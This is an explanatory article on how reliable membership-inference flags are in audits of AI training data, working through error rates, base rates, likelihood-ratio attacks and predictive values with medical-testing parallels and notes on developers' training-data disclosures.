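# How often is a membership-inference flag right? Base rates and false positives in audits of AI training data

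## What a membership-inference audit tests and what it reports

A membership-inference audit is a statistical test of whether particular records were in the data used to train a machine-learning model. Suppose a publisher wants to know which of its 100,000 articles were used to train a commercial language model whose developer has not disclosed the training data. The publisher can send text to the model and measure how well the model predicts it. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than other text. If this evidence is strong enough for an article, the audit flags the article as having been in the training data.

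Researchers usually call the procedure a membership inference attack, because they first studied it as a threat to privacy. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work on genome data, in which researchers tried to tell whether one person's genome was present in a mixture of many. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to machine learning and tested it on models trained on data including retail purchases and hospital discharges.

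### Who wants a flag, and what for

Rights holders have few other ways to find out whether a developer used their work. A US bill, the TRAIN Act, would let a copyright owner ask a federal court to subpoena a developer's training records. The owner would have to swear to a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used the work, according to the *TRAIN Act of 2025 Section by Section Summary* from Senator Welch's office (2025). A flag could support that belief, and the records would then show whether it was right. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) shows that the bill was still a proposal in late November 2026, and the courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use.

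European proposals would make some of these audits unnecessary. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, calls for developers to publish an itemised list of the protected works in their training data. If a developer is not fully transparent, the law could presume that it used a work unless it proved otherwise. The French Senate adopted a bill with such a presumption in April 2026 and sent it to the National Assembly, according to a law firm's note, Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026). Without such rules, outsiders must rely almost entirely on the model's outputs.

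For privacy regulators, the fact that a person's record was in the training data can itself be confidential. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, describe a model trained only on data from patients with HIV or cancer. Anyone who confirms that a person's record was in that data learns the diagnosis. Ye and colleagues note that the ICO in Britain and NIST in the United States have both described membership inference as a potential breach of confidentiality, and that data protection impact assessments increasingly use it.

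A company that audits its own model already knows what the training data contains, and runs the test to see how many records an outsider could identify as training data. A high count is a reason to retrain the model with more protection, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. Jebreel and colleagues think that such audits tend to overstate the danger and that developers then give up accuracy for little benefit.

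People who check benchmarks use membership inference to look for test questions that were in the training data. A correct answer to such a question may reflect recall rather than skill, so a flag is grounds for dropping the question or discounting the score.

Researchers disagree about whether a false flag or a missed member is the worse mistake. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, treat a miss as worse in copyright screening because someone will check the flagged works afterwards. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, give more weight to false flags. A list of suspect documents may support legal action, so the auditor has to control the share of documents that do not belong on it. The disagreement is mostly about how the flags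 will be used. Flags can be wrong fairly often without much harm if they lead to a subpoena or a closer look, but not if a lawyer presents them to a court as proof.

### The trace that training leaves

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 2.3 if it was one tenth. The loss for an article is the average over all its tokens. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the training texts, so an article that was among them tends to have a lower loss than it would otherwise have had.

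The trace is larger when a model overfits, meaning it performs much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Samuel Yeom and colleagues showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) that overfitting is enough by itself to make membership detectable. Shokri and colleagues observed that overfitting is a common cause but not the only one.

In the simplest test, the auditor scores each article by its loss with the sign reversed, so that a higher score means a better prediction, and flags every article that scores above a chosen threshold. This requires the probabilities that the model gave to the article's tokens. Niu and colleagues assume that an auditor can get them from an interface that scores text or from a copy of the model on the auditor's own machines. A chat window that returns only an answer does not provide them.

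*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a serious weakness in this test, using an image classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs, with another 25,000 kept aside as non-members. The loss test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which is slightly worse than chance. A low loss was therefore no evidence that a photograph had been in the training data. A high loss was good evidence that it had not, since the 1% of photographs with the highest loss were all non-members. Loss also depends on how predictable a record is. A formulaic stock-market report will get a low loss from any competent language model, whatever its training data, and an eccentric essay may keep a high loss even after training.

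### Members, non-members and error rates

The model under audit is the target model. A record that was in its training data is a member, and any other record is a non-member. The records that the auditor tests make up the candidate pool, in this case the 100,000 articles. Suppose that 10,000 of them are members and that the test gives these results:

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
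| Flagged | 3,100 | 6,030 | 9,130 |
| Not flagged | 6,900 | 83,970 | 90,870 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags, here 3,100 out of 10,000, or 31%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags, here 6,030 out of 90,000, or 6.7%. The base rate (π) is the share of candidates in the pool that are members, here 10%. Doctors call it prevalence, and papers on membership inference often call it the prior.

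The publisher sees only the right-hand column. It knows that the test flagged 9,130 articles, but not which of them are members. The auditor has to estimate the two error rates from records whose status it already knows, or from models it has trained for the purpose.

Both rates also depend on the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags and misses more members. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is chance and a value of 1 is perfect separation. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of TPR against FPR at every possible threshold.)

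The AUC is a poor guide for an auditor who means to act on individual flags. Carlini and colleagues object that it averages over all false positive rates, including rates above 50%, at which no one would use the test. They recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the loss test on their photographs found no members, although its accuracy was 60%. Even an FPR of 0.1% would produce about 90 false flags among the publisher's 90,000 non-members.

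### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

An auditor needs to know what scores to expect from members, but does not know which records are members. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training shadow models, which imitate the target but are trained on data the auditor has chosen, so the auditor knows which records each one was trained on. They labelled the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out" and used them to train another model to tell the two apart.

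A reference model is any model that the auditor compares with the target by looking at both models' scores for the same record. It may be a shadow model, an earlier checkpoint of the target, or a different model altogether. For instance, when a company has fine-tuned a public model on private data, Niu and colleagues use the original public model as the reference.

Carlini and colleagues used shadow models to deal with the problem of easy records. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA for short, judges each record against the scores to expect for that particular record. For one article it goes like this:

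1. Draw many training sets from data that resembles the target's, put the article into half of them, and train a shadow model on each set.
2. Compute the article's score under every shadow model. This gives one group of scores from models trained with the article and another from models trained without it.
3. Fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to each group. Only four numbers are necessary, a mean and a standard deviation for each curve.
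4. Compute the article's score under the target model, read off the height of both curves at that score, and divide the "with" height by the "without" height.
5. Flag the article if the ratio is above the threshold.

In most of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models. They chose the training sets so that each record fell into exactly half of them, so the same 256 models could be used for every record in the pool. Raw losses do not follow a bell curve, so for a classifier that gives probability p to the correct label, they used the score log(p/(1−p)), which approximately does. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, compared scores on language models and found that the plain loss separated members from non-members better than the models' raw outputs did.

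An article's scores might average 2 under the shadow models trained without it and 3 under those trained with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Suppose it scores 3.5 under the target model. At that score, the "with" curve has a height of 0.352 and the "without" curve 0.130, so the score is about 2.7 times as likely if the article was in the training data as if it was not.

Suppose the formulaic stock-market report has a mean score of 3.4 from models trained without it and 3.6 from models trained with it. It also scores 3.5 under the target model. The two curves are equally high at that point, so the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence either way. A test with a single threshold on the loss would have treated the two articles alike.

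The same curves give the error rates. With the threshold set at 2.7, the auditor flags the first article whenever its score is above 3.5. That happens for 31% of models trained with the article and 6.7% of models trained without it. The table uses these rates, so it describes a pool in which every article has the same curves as this one. The AUC for that pool would be 0.76.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives a theoretical reason for using a ratio. Under the lemma, no test catches more members at a given false positive rate than one that sets a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces a whole model to one score and replaces the real distributions with fitted bell curves.

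Offline LiRA, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the models trained with the record, so the auditor doesn't have to train new models for each new record. The auditor fits only the "without" curve and estimates how often a non-member would score at least as high as the record did. For the article above, that is 6.7% of the time. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than with the full method.

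Even so, training shadow models takes a great deal of computation when the target is a language model. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models to study LiRA, the largest with about a billion parameters. A publisher cannot retrain a commercial model 256 times, and it does not know the full training data or the exact training method. Its shadow models will be smaller than the target and will differ from it in ways the publisher cannot check, so the error rates it measures on them apply to the target only to the extent that the target behaves the same way.

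Published results often ignore this difficulty. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) criticize earlier evaluations for setting the threshold using the target's own membership labels, which an outsider does not have. The terminology is also confusing, because Chen and colleagues use "audit mode" only for tests in which the auditor has those labels and "attack mode" for tests without them, so the publisher's audit would count as "attack mode".

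### From error rates to the reliability of a flag

Even if the publisher had exactly the right error rates, it would not know how far to trust a flag. The TPR and the FPR come from reading down the columns of the table, for records whose status is known. The publisher has only a flag, so it needs to read across the top row, where 3,100 of the 9,130 flagged articles, or about one in three, are members. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision in machine learning, and it depends on the base rate as well as the two error rates.

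Carlini and colleagues preferred the TPR and the FPR to precision because the two rates do not change with the share of members in the population, which is often unknown. That makes it easier to compare tests, but the publisher also needs the precision, which the published figures omit. Many evaluations also use equal numbers of members and non-members, as Jebreel and Sánchez point out, while members are a small minority in most real populations.

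A membership test comes with figures for how often it flags members and how often it flags non-members, but the publisher needs to know how many of its 9,130 flagged articles the developer used.

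## How to turn error rates into the probability that a flag is right

The calculation uses the TPR, the FPR and the base rate. If a candidate pool of 100,000 records contains 1,000 members, the base rate is 1%. Suppose the test has a TPR of 3.8% and an FPR of 1%, which is in the range researchers have measured for tests on language models. It flags 38 of the 1,000 members and 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Of these 1,028 flags, 38 are right, so the PPV is 3.7%.

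An FPR of 1% means that the test wrongly flags 1% of the non-members. It doesn't mean that 99% of flags are right, because this pool has 99 non-members for every member.

For a pool of any size N, there are πN members, and the test flags πN·TPR of them. The other (1−π)N records are non-members, and the test flags (1−π)N·FPR of those. Divide the true flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

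This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. Because it is only a way of counting, it always holds for the rates that the test achieves on the target model and the actual pool. It may not give the right PPV if the auditor measured the rates somewhere else. For example, if the achieved FPR were 2% instead of 1%, there would be 1,980 false flags and the PPV would drop to 1.9%.

Doctors use the same formula with other names for the terms. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, apply it to 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer. A measure based on a blood test was positive for 489 of those 499 men, a TPR of 98%. It was also positive for 1,400 of the 1,663 others, so the PPV was 26%. Since 23% of all the men had clinically significant cancer, a positive result raised the probability only from 23%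 to 26%. A PPV is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. In a pool where 90% of the records are members, an auditor could flag records at random and be right 90% of the time.

### The odds form, and how strong a test has to be

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If the auditor divides the true flags by the false flags, instead of by all the flags, the formula becomes a multiplication:

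PPV/(1−PPV) = π/(1−π) × TPR/FPR

The left side is the odds that a record is a member after a flag. On the right, the first factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone tests the record, and the second is the positive likelihood ratio, LR+. In the pool above, the odds after a flag are 1/99 times 3.8, or about 0.038. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which is again 3.7%.

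This form separates the test's performance from the pool's base rate. The publisher's test in the earlier example had a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 6.7%, so its LR+ was 4.6, not much higher than the 3.8 here. About one in three of its flags was right, a much larger share than here. Nearly all of that difference comes from the base rate, which was 10% there and is 1% here.

An auditor can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the PPV that the audit needs:

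LR+ = PPV/(1−PPV) × (1−π)/π

| Base rate | LR+ for a PPV of 50% | LR+ for a PPV of 80% | LR+ for a PPV of 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 10% | 9 | 36 | 171 |
| 1% | 99 | 396 | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3,996 | 18,981 |

In laboratory medicine, a test commonly needs an LR+ of at least 3 before it is relied on for a positive diagnosis, according to Kallner (2017), in *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*. An LR+ of 3 raises a 50% chance to 75% and a 1% chance to 2.9%.

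The values in the last column are very hard to reach. A TPR cannot exceed 100%, so the LR+ cannot exceed one divided by the FPR. With an FPR of 1%, even a test that found every member would have an LR+ of only 100, and about half of its flags would be wrong at a base rate of 1%. At the same base rate, a test that finds 3.8% of members would need an FPR of about 0.002% to reach a PPV of 95%. Among 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, it would then raise 38 true flags and two false ones.

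### A stricter threshold helps only if LR+ rises

The obvious response to 990 false flags is to raise the threshold. This leaves the base rate of the pool unchanged, so the PPV improves only if the LR+ goes up. It doesn't always. Here are two tests on the same 100,000 records, each at two thresholds:

| Test | FPR | TPR | LR+ | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, looser threshold | 1% | 3.8% | 3.8 | 38 | 990 | 3.7% |
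| A, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 99 | 1.9% |
| B, looser threshold | 1% | 8.8% | 8.8 | 88 | 990 | 8.2% |
| B, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 2.94% | 29.4 | 29.4 | 99 | 23% |

The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the false flags from both tests. It also removes two-thirds of Test B's true flags, but this is worthwhile because the remaining flags are more likely to be right. Test A loses 95% of its true flags, so its list becomes much shorter and less reliable.

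With the loss test, easy records can make the highest scores poor evidence of membership, as they did for Carlini and colleagues' photographs. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) found the same problem with a model trained on shoppers' purchase records. In a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, the loss test had its highest PPV, 73%, at a threshold set for an FPR of 35%. At the strictest threshold, which flagged only records with zero loss, the PPV averaged 33% over five runs and varied widely between them.

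Their remedy was a test that does not flag a record whose loss is too low. It also adds a little random noise to the record and checks whether the loss goes up, since training tends to leave a member near a low point of the loss. On the purchase records, this test reached a PPV of 97.5% with ten non-members for every member, which implies an LR+ of about 390. A very high LR+ is therefore possible, but this model was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training data and 71% on new data, so an auditor should not expect the same result from a model that generalizes well.

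If a test ranked records by their true likelihood ratios, raising the threshold would always remove the flags with the weakest evidence first, and the LR+ could not fall. A fall therefore means that the score ranks the highest-scoring records badly, or that the auditor measured the TPR on too few members to tell whether the LR+ really fell. At a TPR of 0.19%, the test flags about two of a thousand known members, so one flag more or fewer would change the estimated LR+ by about half.

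### Two selected groups and an unselected population

Thomas Vecchio set out this arithmetic for medical tests in 1966, in *Predictive Value of a Single Diagnostic Test in Unselected Populations*. Researchers typically evaluated a diagnostic test on two selected groups, one known to have the disease and one known to be free of it. Physicians then used the test on unselected populations, in which few people had the disease. Even if a test looked excellent in the two groups, most of its positive results in the wider population could be wrong.

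The same test can have very different PPVs at different base rates. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, describes a test with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. Its PPV is 82% if half the people tested have the condition and 19% if one in twenty does. Kallner calculates a PPV of 8.4% for a test with the same two rates when the prevalence is 2%.

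Almost thirty years after Vecchio, *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making* (1995) still warned that the predictive values in published reports could mislead clinicians, because most diseases are rarer among the patients they see than in the populations researchers study. It recommended that published figures take prevalence into account.

Balanced evaluations of membership tests use the same two-group design. Test A at its looser threshold would have a precision of 79% in such an evaluation, but with the same error rates its precision is 3.7% in the pool with a 1% base rate. Someone who read only the 79% figure in a paper might well trust the test's flags too much.

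In practice, the error rates may also change. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every prevalence only if we assume that disease status alone affects the test result. The equivalent assumption for an audit is that the known non-members score like the non-members in the pool, and the auditor has to check this separately.

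### How often people get this wrong

Ward Casscells and colleagues (1978) asked 60 medical students and physicians at Harvard how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 people, the one person with the disease and about 50 healthy people would test positive. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

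Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014 and got much the same result. Of 61 physicians, other hospital staff and students, 14 answered correctly, including six of the 25 attending physicians and two of the ten medical students. The most common answer was again 95%.

The question is flawed because it omits the test's sensitivity, but that doesn't excuse an answer of 95%. Even if the test detected every case, the correct answer would be only 2%. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, fixed this omission by stating a sensitivity of 100%. They surveyed 553 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, and the median answer was still 95%.

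People who answer 95% have apparently confused the chance that a healthy person tests negative with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. Lawyers call a closely related mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

Morgan and colleagues also asked about ordinary patients, including a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors for breast cancer. The practitioners' median estimate of her chance of having it was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The medical evidence supported 0.2–0.3% before and 3–9% after. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimates across their scenarios to the starting probability. In some scenarios, the practitioners adjusted for the test result about as much as they should have, but started far too high. Auditors are probably open to the same error. A publisher already convinced that a developer took its articles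 can apply the formula correctly and still get the wrong answer because it used the wrong base rate.

The most famous problem of this kind is also about mammograms, and comes from David Eddy's work in the early 1980s. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a lightly adapted version. The probability of breast cancer is 1%, and the probability of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman who has it and 9.6% for a woman who doesn't. The probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer is therefore 7.8%, but 95 out of 100 physicians put it at 70–80%, according to *Explaining computation of predictive values*. Eddy's sample was informal, so the exact share means little, but the surveys with better designs also suggest that physicians tend to overestimate this kind of probability.

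Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of the trouble comes from how the numbers are presented. They recommended natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one whole population. Stated this way, Eddy's problem has 10,000 women, of whom 100 have breast cancer. Of those 100, 80 get a positive mammogram, as do 950 of the 9,900 others. The reader can then see that 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive mammogram have cancer. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, 48% of participants solved problems in this form, compared with 22% when the problems used probabilities. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports that managers improved by a similar factor, from 19.7% of answers correct to 38.8%.

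The meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs confirms the benefit of natural frequencies but makes it look less impressive. Its averages were 24% correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). About three-quarters of people therefore still failed with natural frequencies. In an earlier summary, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016), McDowell and Jacobs noted that the advantage was smaller when both versions of a problem came with a visual aid.

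Pighin and colleagues (2016) argue that one study's high success rate came from how its researchers coded the answers and does not prove that natural frequencies help. Weber and colleagues accept that natural frequencies help and ask why so many people fail to benefit from them. Many of their participants converted the counts they were given back into probabilities, then got lost in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues suspect this is partly because schools teach students to treat probabilities as the proper method.

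Counts are not the best format for every problem. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problems in two formats, counts and odds with a likelihood ratio, in random order. After one positive test, 36.2% found the PPV from counts and 21.6% found it from odds. After two positive tests in a row, 10.6% found it from odds and 4.9% from counts, because the odds format needs only a second multiplication, provided the tests are independent. Since few students found the PPV after two tests in either format, an auditor would be wise to calculate and state it, whatever format the error rates come in.

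### The limit that differential privacy sets

Some models have a mathematical upper limit on the PPV of any test. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one record in the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy.

A flag is one such outcome. The chance of flagging a record when it is a member can therefore be at most e^ε times the chance of flagging it when it is not, plus δ:

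TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ

The same reasoning applies to the outcome "no flag", and it forces the test to miss some members:

1 − TPR ≥ e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − FPR)

Jayaraman and colleagues turn this into a limit on the PPV. Let T be the highest TPR that both inequalities allow (and never more than 1), and let γ be the number of non-members per member in the pool. Then:

PPV ≤ T / (T + γ·FPR)

In the example from Jayaraman and colleagues, ε is 5, δ is 0.00001, the FPR is 1% and there are 100 non-members for every member. Since e^5 is about 148, the first inequality doesn't limit the TPR, and the second limits it to 99.3%. The "advantage" of a test, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues introduced in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, is the TPR minus the FPR. Here it could be as high as 0.98 out of a possible 1, and a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the model had almost no privacy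 left. But the PPV could be at most about 0.5, so, as Jayaraman and colleagues point out, a flag would be right only about half the time.

The figure of 0.5 is for an FPR of 1%, and a stricter test could do somewhat better. As long as the FPR is much larger than δ, the first inequality limits the LR+ to about e^ε at any threshold. In the same pool, this limits the PPV to about 60% when ε is 5 and to less than 3% when ε is 1. A PPV of 95% at a base rate of 1% would require an ε of at least 7.5, because e^7.5 is roughly the LR+ of 1,881 in the table above.

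This ceiling is most useful to a company that audits its own model and knows its ε. A publisher can use it only if the developer trained with differential privacy and disclosed the settings. The actual probability that a flag is right may also be lower than the ceiling. In experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues, attacks on the private models succeeded only when ε was well above the levels at which the theory offers meaningful protection.

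### The dispute over which figure to report

Jebreel and colleagues object to the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommended, the TPR at a low FPR, because it doesn't account for how rare members usually are. They want a test to identify some members at an FPR near zero and also to reach a precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10%, which they consider generous to the attacker. They chose 95% because at a lower precision, a person whose record is flagged could plausibly deny having been in the data. By the formula above, a precision of 95% at that base rate requires an LR+ of 171, for example a TPR of about 17% at an FPR of 0.1%.

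Medical statisticians have had much the same argument. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* assigns sensitivity and specificity to assessing a technology, and predictive values to deciding what to do about a patient. *How to Ease the Pain* adds that comparing tests by their predictive values is valid only if researchers evaluated them at the same prevalence. Otherwise, a poor test could look better than a good one just because its developers tried it on a group where more people had the disease.

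The same division of labor works for audits. A researcher comparing tests needs only their error rates, but someone acting on a flag must also choose a base rate. If an audit reports the TPR without a base rate, readers have to supply their own, and they may well assume 50% without noticing.

To calculate the PPV from a TPR at a stated FPR, the reader needs only the prior odds. Dividing the TPR by the FPR gives the LR+, and multiplying that by the prior odds gives the odds that a flag is right. A precision from a balanced evaluation can also be converted to an LR+ by dividing it by one minus itself, because the prior odds in that evaluation are 1.

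AUC and advantage are much less useful for working out the PPV. Kallner points out that any number of curves can have the same AUC, so it does not determine the LR+ at the threshold an auditor would use. Advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, but the PPV depends on the ratio of the two. Test A at its looser threshold and test B at its stricter threshold both have an advantage of 2.8 percentage points, yet 3.7% of test A's flags are right, compared with 23% of test B's.

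### What the score of one record adds

The PPV is an average over every record that the test flags, from those that barely passed the threshold to those far above it. An auditor who knows a record's exact score can calculate a more specific probability by using the odds form with the likelihood ratio for that score in place of the LR+.

In the publisher's pool, where the base rate is 10%, 34% of the flags were right. An article that scores 3.5, the threshold, has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, so its probability of membership is only 23%. For an article that scores 5, the same two curves give a ratio of 12.2 and a probability of 58%. Both articles get a flag, but the group's 34% is too high for the first and too low for the second.

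The two ratios are easy to confuse. On a plot of TPR against FPR, the LR+ at a threshold is the slope of the line from the origin to that threshold's point, while the ratio for one exact score is the slope of the curve itself at that point. Kallner treats the two as equal, but here the LR+ is 4.6 and the ratio for the exact score is 2.7. Using the LR+ for an article that barely passed the threshold would overstate the evidence.

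The prior odds can also differ from record to record. In medicine, *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* notes that predictive values vary within a population because disease is more common in some risk groups than in others. Similarly, a publisher might have reason to think that a developer was more likely to collect its free articles than its paywalled ones. Using one base rate for both would understate the probability that a flag on a free article is right and overstate it for a paywalled article.

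This calculation depends on both curves being accurate at the score in question, which for strong evidence lies in their tails. With LiRA's usual 256 shadow models, each curve is fitted to only 128 scores. An auditor who wants a PPV of 95% at a base rate of 1% needs a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,900, which in practice means a score that models trained without the record almost never produce. Probably none of the 128 models trained without it came close to that score, so the height of the "without" curve there comes entirely from the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve.

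A small departure from that assumption can matter a lot. Suppose the "without" scores have a mean of 0, the "with" scores have a mean of 4, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the record scores 4. The ratio is about 2,980, and at a base rate of 1% the probability of membership is 97%. Now suppose that one in 50 of the "without" scores comes from a curve three times as wide. That would affect only two or three of the 128 models, which the auditor could easily overlook, but the ratio falls to about 330 and the probability to 77%. Even if the shape is right, the ratio would fall from 2,980 to about 820 if the true standard deviation of the "without" scores were 1.1 instead of 1.

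The PPV of the whole group avoids this weakness when the auditor measures the TPR and FPR by counting flags among records of known status, because counting assumes nothing about the shape of a curve. The auditor can use the same records to check the individual probabilities. In a pool with the same base rate, about 90% of the known records that the method gives a probability of about 90% should be members. If only 60% are, the tails are probably wrong, and the group's PPV is the safer figure.

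## How to choose and estimate the base rate

The base rate for a particular novel depends on the other books in the candidate pool, even though whether the novel was in a model's training data is a fixed fact. Suppose a developer trained on 90% of the books in a pirated online library. If the pool is that library, the base rate is 90%. If the pool is all books in print, it might be 2%. With an LR+ of 4.6, as in the publisher's test, a flag on the novel is 98% likely to be right in the first pool and 9% likely in the second. An auditor who knows that the novel was in the pirated library should use the 90% base rate, because the 2% rate doesn't take that information into account.

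Doctors face the same problem when they start using a test on the general public after using it on referred patients, who usually already have some sign of the disease. Prevalence also varies between countries. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. The prevalence was 4.7% in the United States and 54.6% in Ivory Coast. One test found slightly more cases, but its FPR was 14%, compared with 1% for the other. Switching to it would add 37.7 false positives for every extra case found in the United States, but only 1.5 in Ivory Coast. Bentley and colleagues conclude that thresholds should be set locally, though they acknowledge that holding the error rates constant across countries is a simplification.

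Many privacy audits resemble the American case in having a low base rate. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city. A base rate of 50% would be far too high there. But a low base rate is no safer as a default, because if a developer collected most of a publisher's website, most of that publisher's articles could be members.

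An auditor with evidence that some records were easier to collect can divide the pool. Suppose 20,000 of the publisher's 100,000 articles are free to read and 40% of those are members, while only 2.5% of the 80,000 paywalled articles are. The overall base rate is still 10%, and the test has the same error rates as before:

| Articles | Number | Members | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
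| Free | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,480 | 804 | 76% |
| Paywalled | 80,000 | 2,000 | 620 | 5,226 | 11% |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,100 | 6,030 | 34% |

The auditor should divide the articles into pools before looking at any scores. Putting the high-scoring articles in a separate pool and giving that pool a high base rate would count the same evidence twice.

### What developers disclose

Public information rarely gives a base rate directly for frontier models, the most capable models available. Developers mostly list categories of data. Anthropic's training notice, for example, mentions public web pages and third-party datasets, which may include physical texts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found almost nothing of interest in the data documentation for Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines Lab trained on 45 trillion tokens.

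The EU's AI Act was supposed to improve on this by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should name the large public datasets used and list the top 10% of the web domains the developer scraped. The obligation began on 2 August 2025 for new models. The EU's AI Office could enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

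Developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI and Google for offering only brief descriptions in their model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. The best grades went mostly to smaller or open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

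OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The template asks for domains, but OpenAI gives types of site, such as legal resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl and types of site, and mentions specialized datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. Google lists sectors for Gemma 4. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

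The disclosed sizes don't help estimate the base rate either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are both in the top band, "more than 10 trillion" text tokens. Kieran Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, points out that a model with only three billion parameters is in that band too. If the publisher's 100,000 articles average 1,000 tokens, they would make up 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens, so the developer could have used all of them or none without visibly changing the total.

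OpenAI says the training data for GPT-6 Astra ends no later than 6 August 2026, so an article first published that September has a base rate of zero for that version of the model. The publisher should leave such articles out of the pool. If OpenAI later trained the model on newer data, the publisher would have to check for an updated summary.

### What court records can add

A court can make a developer disclose its records, so litigation may produce better evidence than a voluntary description. That evidence usually covers only the works in dispute, and a case may end before anyone establishes which of them the developer used. The law firm Banner Witcoff describes a settlement between Anthropic and book authors over pirated material. The works covered by a settlement like this could make a good candidate pool, but the base rate would still be uncertain because a developer can download a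 book and never train on it.

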